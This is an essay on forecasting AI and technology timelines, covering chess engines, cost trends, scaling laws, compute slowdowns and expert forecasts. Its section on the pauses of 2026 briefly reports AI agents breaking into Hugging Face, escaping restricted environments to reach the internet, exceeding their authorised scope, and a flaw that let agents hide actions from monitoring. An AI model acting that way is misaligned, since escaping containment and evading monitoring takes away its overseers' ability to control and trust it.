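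IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the speed its designers had planned for 1992, so part of the delay came from the hardware. The rest has to do with how much speed was needed to match Kasparov. By the designers' figures, he was rated 300 points above Deep Thought and each doubling of speed was worth about 80 points, so a machine 13 times as fast as Deep Thought should have caught him.

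Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, used a lower estimate. He extended experiments by the programmer Ken Thompson, which suggested that doubling the speed of a grandmaster-level machine added only about 40 rating points. At that rate, catching Kasparov would take a machine about 180 times as fast as Deep Thought. Deep Blue was about 270 times as fast.

If speed had doubled every year from mid-1990, Kasparov's defeat would have come in early 1994 by the first figure and around the start of 1998 by the second. We can pick the second figure, which gives a very good estimate, only because we know the result. Robinson's own forecast was bolder, because he also expected large gains from running many processors at once. He thought a machine rated near 3,000 was possible within five years, though he warned that nobody knew how such an unbalanced player would do against the best humans. Leading computer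 scientists had already lost a series of bets to the chess master David Levy because they were overconfident.

The value of a doubling later fell further. *The new chess world champion* (2014) puts it at about 30 points, compared with an estimate of 50 ten years earlier. A forecaster who measures such a relationship while it is steep will predict too early a date for reaching the threshold.

The trend-based forecasts missed by far fewer years than Simon's, but they were made much nearer the event. Hsu and his colleagues expected to need two years and took nearly seven. *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, a newspaper column from early 1989, reports that the former correspondence world champion Hans Berliner predicted Deep Thought's successor would be stronger than Kasparov within three years. It took about eight. Relative to the predicted wait, these errors are almost as large as Simon's. *ComputerChess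 History* made a safer prediction around 1990, that it might still take a few years to defeat Kasparov.

Kasparov made the opposite error. Hsu and colleagues recount that when he was asked in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he replied, "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later.

Chess programs improved very steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the ratings of the best programs on a Swedish list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was worth about four years of normal progress, partly because the list's organisers tested programs on newer computers. But steady progress in ratings doesn't determine when a machine will win a match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that Deep Blue could win without being the stronger player overall. On the Swedish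 list, the best machine rating didn't pass the best human rating until 2006.

The computing power needed also depends on the software. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. If somebody had found its methods then, Kasparov could have lost to a much cheaper machine three years earlier than he did. The trend in search speed did not show that this shortcut existed.

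### Fifty-three technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) ran a broader test of the same kind of model, using the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. For every possible starting date in the past, they estimated the trend from the five yearly cost changes before it and forecast the years after it. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead.

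In their model, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that build up after the forecast, as in the threshold model. The second comes from error in the estimated slope, which is only rough with five yearly changes and throws the forecast off further with every year ahead. With five changes, the typical error at twenty years is about nine times the error at one year. Using sixteen changes cuts the twenty-year error by about a third.

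The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks. This suggests that years of unusually fast progress tend to follow one another, as do slow years. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in the shocks.

They forecast costs, which we can convert into dates with the threshold model. On their figures, and allowing for runs of good and bad years, transistors take an average of 4.6 years to become ten times cheaper, with a standard deviation of 1.4 years. Solar panels take an average of 23 years, with a standard deviation of about ten. Transistors had larger yearly shocks, but they also improved about five times as fast, so a bad year delayed them less. A slow trend therefore makes the date uncertain even if the trend continues unbroken.

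Farmer and Lafond also forecast the price of solar panels from 2013 onwards. Their central forecast for 2024 works out at about 27 cents per watt in 2013 money. By late 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for around ten cents per watt, which is far below the central forecast but still within the model's 95% prediction interval.

Across all 53 technologies, forecasts up to eleven years ahead had no detectable bias. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though far fewer technologies had enough data to test this.

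These are all forecasts of cost, and production may be harder to extrapolate. Farmer and Lafond noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. Forecasts about AI depend on both kinds of trend, because developers have increased computing power through higher spending as well as cheaper chips.

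### Do we remember only the trends that lasted?

Moore's law is famous because it continued for decades. If people forget the trends that stopped, the ones they remember will make extrapolation look more reliable than it is.

The test on 53 technologies has this problem too. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear power. They decided which to drop using each technology's whole history, which a forecaster halfway through it wouldn't have had. The errors grew in the same way when they removed half of the remaining technologies at random, but that can't show how forecasts for the 13 would have done. Their chemical data, from a book published in 1972, also end that year and so miss the 1973 oil crisis.

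Still, the trends that remained weren't smooth. Several changed direction or speed, and the errors include the effect of those changes. So the test gives a fair idea of how uneven progress is in technologies that keep improving, but not of how often technologies stop improving.

A better test would use forecasts chosen before anyone knew which trends would last. In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. According to Coefficient Giving's *Evaluation some technology forecasts year 2000*, Kahn's biographer called the book the most important work in futurology, so people remember the list for more than its successes.

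Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel of technologists and futurists to judge the 100 forecasts on the list. The panel rated fewer than half as good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field.

*The future is not what it used to be* (1998) gives a reason for the difference. Kahn and Wiener extended the trends of 1966 in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living, and so expected far more than happened. Electronics was the only field where extending the trend would have predicted too little. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also accepts that most technology forecasts are too optimistic, but names computers and mobile phones as exceptions that surprised even some of their inventors.

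Albright's figures support the idea that scale-driven fields are easier to forecast, but they don't measure how accurate the dates were, because a forecast of an innovation "by 2000" counts as correct whether the innovation arrives in 1975 or 1999. If electronics improved faster than its old trend, some of the computing forecasts were probably counted as correct because they allowed far too much time.

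Albright concluded that forecasters should look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, where falling costs let more people experiment and so keep the trend going. That is sensible advice, but by then he could already see which trends had lasted. For example, in 1967 aircraft had been getting faster for sixty years, but airliners today fly no faster than the jets of that time.

### Energy costs fell faster than forecast

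Forecasters who don't trust trends can ask experts instead. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested both approaches on six energy technologies. It took forecasts that experts had made in earlier years, produced forecasts from simple models using only the data available at the time, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. Some of the models assumed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, as in Moore's law. Others used Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

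The models' ranges contained the 2019 costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer. But both approaches underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies, together with social and market forces, changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six misses aren't independent.

The error can be large, as it was for wind power. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), costs fell much faster in the five years after a 2015 survey than the surveyed experts had predicted. A group of experts surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the earlier group had forecast.

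Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that experts also tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so actual costs and performance fall outside them too often. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', so they may also prove too narrow.

Energy cost forecasts don't all err in the same direction. According to Farmer and Lafond, experts for decades forecast the cost of American nuclear power at about a third of what it turned out to be, and the forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. One possible explanation is that factories make solar panels by the million, while each nuclear plant is a large construction project. Meng and colleagues found that the models' cost forecasts for 2030 were lower than the experts' for technologies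 made of many small units, and higher for the others.

Checking Moore's law against Wright's gives a forecaster little help in catching such errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both laws on past data and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. Production often grows exponentially, so a trend per year (Moore's) and a trend per doubling of production (Wright's) give almost the same forecast, and their agreement adds little evidence.

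### Moravec's date for human-level machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known threshold forecasts about AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He compared the retina with computer programs that did similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and estimated that a machine would need about ten trillion operations a second to match a person. He then extrapolated the fall in the price of computing power and predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

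The hardware arrived early, but it could not do what a person can. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer with about that much power for roughly $5 million. In 2020 Sony's PlayStation 5 offered a similar figure for $500, although a games console does simpler arithmetic than a scientific supercomputer.

Moravec's critics therefore count 2010 as a failed forecast. They argue that he estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, when training one takes far more. His two dates imply that a given amount of computing power becomes ten times cheaper about every five years. At that rate, underestimating the required computing power by a factor of 1,000 makes the predicted date fifteen years too early, even if the hardware forecast is perfect. With tenfold growth every year, the same mistake would make it three years too early.

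Moravec's admirers credit him with a different claim. In the dialogue organised by Habryka, Cotra said that Moravec was "looking super good right now" because almost everyone who had come close to predicting when AI would start getting interesting had reasoned from computing power. The alternative was that a brilliant insight would let a small computer do what nature does with a large one. Cotra thought people should have given that less than even odds, even before seeing any evidence.

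Both judgements can be right. Moravec picked the right input and forecast its price well, but he misjudged the threshold for a human-level machine. The admirers' version is also easier to satisfy, because "interesting" has no fixed meaning and people can decide afterwards when AI became interesting.

Cotra and Kokotajlo differed for the same reason. One question was whether an AI system has to practise long tasks to learn them. In Habryka's dialogue, Kokotajlo recalled that Cotra's original model put most of its probability on training with fairly long or very long tasks. He thought most of the training could use short ones. For example, a system might learn from 100 trillion predictions of the next moment, plus only 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each.

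If we count each prediction as one second, the long tasks in his example add up to 100 trillion seconds and only double the total. But if all 100 trillion examples lasted between ten thousand and a million seconds, roughly as he described Cotra's middle case, the total would be four to six orders of magnitude larger. Experience with language models helped answer the question, and by the time of the dialogue Cotra agreed that short tasks plus some further adjustment looked like the default.

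### What scale predicts in current AI

Developers can predict one property of a language model very well. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and this falls along a smooth curve as the model and its training data grow. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/T^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and T is the number of word pieces in the training text. The first term is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion word pieces, the loss is about 1.94. Making both ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81.

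Researchers at Epoch AI later disputed the constants in this formula but kept its general form. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But nobody can tell from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 whether the larger model will be able to prove a theorem or book a flight. This is partly because many tasks have steps that must all succeed. On a task with 50 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it completes about 60%. The task score stays near zero while the model steadily improves, then climbs quickly. Measuring each step separately might make the climb predictable, but nobody has a list of the steps for most real tasks.

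Trends in smaller models' results sometimes fail to predict even whether a larger model will do better or worse. In one test, models have to judge whether a bet was sensible given what the person knew when they made it, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. In 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how well small models' results on particular tasks predict those of larger models, and found that the results followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

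An index that combines many tasks is easier to forecast. Suppose AI systems could acquire 100 skills, each with its own threshold of scale, and the thresholds scatter independently around an increase of eight orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of three. After an increase of eight orders of magnitude, the systems should have about 50 of the skills, give or take five. A forecaster can predict that number well without knowing which skills they will be. But errors in the estimated thresholds cancel out only if they are independent. If every threshold is two orders of magnitude higher than estimated, the systems will have only about 25 of the skills.

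Results from 2025 and 2026 show a similar contrast. Cotra's forecast for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been close so far, while the median forecasts in the 2025 survey were too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench.

One accurate forecast of an index is weak evidence, especially when it covers only a year or two. Someone who uses the index to predict when AI will be able to run a laboratory also still has to judge what score that would take, just as Moravec had to judge how much computing power would match a brain.

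## What can make progress by scale run late?

A forecaster can judge the threshold correctly and still predict too early a date if the input's growth slows. This slowdown can add decades to the late end of a forecast without changing the early end.

In the blood-test example, the company's threshold is about eight orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of three. Its screening capacity grows tenfold a year for eight years. After that, the company can't afford as many new machines, and capacity grows by only a quarter of an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.8.

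If we ignore the yearly shocks, the median stays at eight years, because the company has even odds of finding the molecule before growth slows. For a 90% chance, it needs an increase of about 11.8 orders of magnitude, which would take about 12 years at the old rate. At the new rate, the last 3.8 orders of magnitude take 15 years instead of four, so the 90th percentile moves to about 23 years.

| Growth after year eight | Median | 90th percentile | Chance of success in year nine, if still searching |
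|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 8 years | 12 years | 26% |
| About threefold a year | 8 years | 16 years | 13% |
| About 1.8-fold a year | 8 years | 23 years | 7% |
| None | 8 years | never | 0% |

If growth stops altogether, there is a 50% chance that the company never finds the molecule by screening.

The date of the slowdown matters as much as its depth. If growth had dropped to 1.8-fold after four years, the median would have risen from eight years to twenty. If it had dropped after twelve, the 90th percentile wouldn't have changed. But forecasters rarely know the date. A commenter on Cotra's *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) objected that her yearly probabilities fell too sharply after 2040, since even people who expect computing power to level off can't be very confident about when. A forecaster who spreads the probability of the slowdown's start over several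 years will get a gentler fall, and some of the delay will move into the early half of the forecast.

### What slower growth in computing power would do to AI

METR found that the time horizon of AI systems on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The computing power developers used also grew exponentially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how a slowdown in the growth of computing power would affect the growth of the time horizon.

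They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute, which is training computation C multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, A. In terms of growth rates, this gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which use computing power E, and that improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones:

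dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ.

Dividing by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This ratio stays constant only if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and the model soon settles into that state. If developers also split their computing power between training and experiments in fixed proportions, C and E grow at the same rate, so

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power.

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon does too, as long as γ stays the same. Whitfill and colleagues argue that γ must have been constant from 2019 to 2025, since both trends were close to exponential.

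Two steady trends can't show that one causes the other, because the number of AI researchers and the money invested were rising too. The causal claim comes from the assumptions, so the paper tests one consequence of that claim. Models in the same family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training computation. Within a family, the logarithm of the time horizon should therefore rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, with the same slope for every family.

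Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, over about four orders of magnitude of computation. They estimated many of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they adjusted for some models having too little training text for their size. The slope was about 0.45, which means ten times the computation makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if the algorithms don't change. But the largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers don't consider the test decisive.

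Their forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on computing power up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because the 80% milestone is further away, so more of the wait falls in the period of slower growth. The blood-test company's 90th percentile moved for the same reason.

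The delays grow if γ falls as models get larger, as the weaker results for the largest models might suggest. When the forecast allows for this, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. The scenario is meant mainly as an illustration, and it depends on one company's spending plans from 2025.

### Can AI speed up its own research?

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. This could make the delay much shorter. In the model, only computing power produces better algorithms, so adding researchers, whether people or AI systems, makes no difference.

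They also tried a version that includes human researchers. It uses an estimate that better algorithms at OpenAI depend about two thirds on researchers' work and one third on computing power. If computing power grows half as fast while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, the time horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

Adding people barely changes the result, but adding AI researchers might. With the same figures, and computing power growing fourfold a year before the slowdown, total research work would have to grow about sevenfold a year to make up for the loss. A company couldn't hire people that fast, but it might be able to run enough AI researchers, although they also need chips.

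This was already an issue in the 2023 dialogue that Habryka organised. Kokotajlo, who then worked on improving OpenAI's models, thought his team could improve algorithms about ten times faster with AI engineers who matched its human ones, but he accepted that the company wouldn't get its chips much sooner. Cotra thought a tenfold speed-up would require more than a system that seemed to be doing an engineer's job. In later comments, one participant estimated from people's reports that the actual productivity gain was around 5% to 30%.

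By 2026 some researchers had raised their expectations sharply. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), the author raises the estimated chance that AI systems will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The author also expects that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. That is far ahead of either date for one-month tasks in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, but the author's prediction covers only tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are cheap and easy to check.

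The recent proofs in mathematics suggest that AI systems can supply new ideas too. But a computer can check a proof in Lean without any experiment, whereas AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. If they already have more good ideas than they have the chips to test, more ideas won't help much. AI systems could still save computing power by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

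The evidence so far supports a large speed-up in programming better than one in research as a whole. METR's randomised trial, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, shows that people can misjudge even the gain in programming, but it tested the tools of early 2025. I would treat the delays Whitfill and colleagues describe as what happens if chips remain the bottleneck, not as a central forecast.

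### Money, chips and power

Developers can increase computing power very quickly while they are spending far less than they can afford. In the dialogue, Cotra said companies had been training AI systems for sums that were small to them, and she expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, she thought, growth would require more data centres, more chip factories and more factories to make chipmaking machines.

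Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, gives a rough idea of how long the money could last. Patel, a podcaster, wrote the essay as a debate between two invented characters, a believer in scaling and a sceptic. The believer claims that developers could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 needed before spending even 1% of the world's annual output. If training computation keeps growing at its recent rate of about 4.5-fold a year, developers would reach that level in 2029, about six years after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Cheaper chips or a willingness to spend more than 1% would give them more time. The believer points out that British railway investment reached 7% of national output in 1847.

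Erdil expected the limit at about the same time. In his median scenario, the largest training runs reach between 10²⁸ and 10³⁰ operations sometime between 2028 and 2033, after which shortages make further growth increasingly difficult. He expected software progress to slow too, as Whitfill and colleagues' model also implies.

These limits are known unknowns, because everyone in the debate knows that this kind of growth can't continue forever, but not when it will slow or by how much. AI companies' revenue has mostly grown faster than forecasters expected, which gives them more to spend on chips. But a chip factory takes years to build, and so do power stations and connections to the grid. If companies order too few of them now, extra money in 2029 won't fix the shortage that year.

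### Ideas that keep scaling useful

More computing power can also stop helping because researchers run out of something else, which Patel's sceptic thought would be training text. The sceptic estimated that an AI system able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times as much good training text as existed, and that developers would run short within a year. Models would then have to learn from their own output, and nobody had publicly shown that this could raise their underlying abilities.

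The believer replied that a model needs to succeed only occasionally for reinforcement learning to start working. If it solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, researchers can reward that attempt and train the model to produce more like it. The success rate might then rise to ten in a hundred and later to ninety, when researchers can move on to harder problems.

Patel published the debate in December 2023. Nine months later, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In a later comment on Habryka's dialogue, one person cited o1 and its successor o3 as evidence that this kind of training works at scale and could go much further. *The case for AGI by 2030* lists this training among four drivers of recent progress, along with training on more text and giving models longer to think. The new idea therefore gave developers more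 things to scale rather than replacing scaling.

In the same comments, Kokotajlo reported two surprises that roughly cancelled out, and he left his median at 2027. Training on ever more text seemed to be slowing down earlier than he had expected, apparently for lack of data, but scores on the tests he cared about most had risen faster in 2024 than he expected.

A trend line that covers several such ideas already includes the usual wait for them. But AI has needed only a few ideas this important, so past waits are weak evidence of how long the next one might take. Suppose the company's screening method works for only the first six of the eight orders of magnitude. To go further, the company needs an idea that arrives at an unknown rate, with a median wait of one year.

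If a field's researchers start looking for a new idea only when they get stuck, there is a 10% chance they lose more than nine years. If they start three years earlier, there is a 75% chance they find the idea in time and lose nothing. But if they still don't have it by then, the median further wait is four years. A field that depends on occasional ideas may therefore keep to its trend for a long time and then fall far behind.

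### How much progress comes from algorithms?

The effect of a chip shortage depends on how much progress comes from better algorithms and whether those improvements would continue. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms account for a little under half of the total growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale.

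The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year, which would put the share due to algorithms between about 30% and 70%. The method also relies on only two model families.

If developers' computing power stopped growing entirely but algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would still grow at a little under half its old rate on the logarithmic scale. A slowdown of that size after year eight would put the blood-test company's 90th percentile at about 16 years. But in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, algorithms need more and more experiments to keep improving at a steady rate, so algorithmic progress would also slow towards zero. Forecasters who agree about the supply of chips can therefore disagree by decades about the late tail.

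### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. There was also early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk the company defines.

In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It said its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to research, and many Astra experiments had to wait until engineers moved them to safer systems. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company said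 it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

Anthropic also said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

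The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This delays customers' access, but it needn't delay research as much, because a company can keep studying a model it hasn't released.

These pauses delay progress by weeks. An 11-day pause pushes later dates back by about 11 days, or less if new chips keep arriving during the pause. OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. Even if that applied to everything the company did, it would cause a one-off delay of about a month at tenfold growth a year.

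Both sides of the 2023 argument over Hofstadter's law described a real kind of delay. A single pause adds a fixed amount to the wait, as Kokotajlo supposed, while slower growth multiplies the time remaining. Repeated pauses also multiply the wait. A company that stopped for 11 days every three months would lose about 12% of its time, so eight years of work would take about nine.

More pauses seem likely. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. OpenAI also expects developing and testing models to become riskier as the models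 become more capable, so later pauses could be longer.

A pause at one company delays the whole field only if its competitors can't make the same advance first. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI, which was slowing down, with Meta, which was pressing ahead. But Anthropic paused the same summer as OpenAI, and both companies were struggling to contain capable agents. If every developer meets that problem when its agents reach about the same level of ability, it is a shared obstacle.

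Government limits could cause a longer delay. In 2023, Habryka asked the three forecasters how much they had allowed for governments and companies slowing progress. Kokotajlo said he had assumed a delay of no more than a year. Cotra included such delays in the late tail of her forecast, but expected most of them to come from the regulation and public attention that any important technology attracts. A commenter on her 2022 update argued that governments could easily control chip factories, which are few and cost billions of dollars. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, for example, forecasts that assumed no regulation would look very poor in hindsight. Another person replied that people probably wouldn't call for serious limits until it was too late.

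### How long could the wait be?

Cotra's forecast in the dialogue is the closest of the three to the slowdown example. She gave about a 25% chance that AI systems could do 99% of remote jobs within the three or four years before cheap scaling ran out, and her median was 13 years. This implies that the chance of success in each year, if it hadn't happened yet, starts at about 8% and later averages about 4%. She assumed that more computing power would keep bringing the goal closer, but more slowly and at greater expense.

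Erdil's forecast has a much longer tail. His median was 40 years, with a one in three chance of more than 75 years and a one in five chance of more than 175. He said these numbers came from intuition, but they closely match the curve for an idea that arrives at an unknown rate, S(t) = 1/(1 + t/40), where S(t) is the chance that the idea hasn't arrived after t years.

| Wait | Erdil's probability | Idea at an unknown rate, median 40 years | Idea at a known rate, median 40 years |
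|---|---|---|---|
| More than 75 years | 33% | 35% | 27% |
| More than 175 years | 20% | 19% | 5% |

That fits Erdil's doubts about whether the compute-based models were right. Kokotajlo asked him why the remaining engineering should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil could only explain why it shouldn't take 300. He didn't find it very plausible that AI would still be out of reach after 300 years of better hardware and software.

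Patel split his probability similarly. He gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce human-level AI by 2040. He gave the other 30% to the possibility that language models and anything like them would fail, which he thought would make the path much longer. He wrote this before o1, and much of his doubt was about whether models could learn from their own output. That part of his 30% now looks too high.

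Ord argues for a wide range of dates on other grounds in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He points out that well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone who forecasts a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some equally informed people see things more clearly. Many well-informed people also have wide ranges, even when they are known for a single early date.

Kokotajlo's recent forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the single most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance that it will happen by then. Ord's forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong.

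| Forecast | 10% chance within | Median | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (2026) | about 1 year | about 4 years | about 25 years |
| Ord (2026) | 3 years | about 12 years | 100 years |

Ord's argument is a good reason to distrust a narrow range, but it doesn't show how wide the range should be. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the goal, and Ord admits that his own is loose. People who read the same few analyses may also share the same mistake, so even the full spread of their opinions could be too narrow. Forecasts have also changed a lot. According to figures Ord cites, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about 5 in five years.

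Slower growth in computing power can't easily produce tails as long as these. When the blood-test company's growth fell to a quarter of its old rate, its 90th percentile was still less than three times its median. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile is about six times his median and Ord's is about eight times his, close to the ratio of nine for an idea that arrives at an unknown rate. A forecaster who wants to justify a tail that long needs to give real weight to something worse than a slowdown, such as growth stopping, governments halting development for decades, or scale not being enough.
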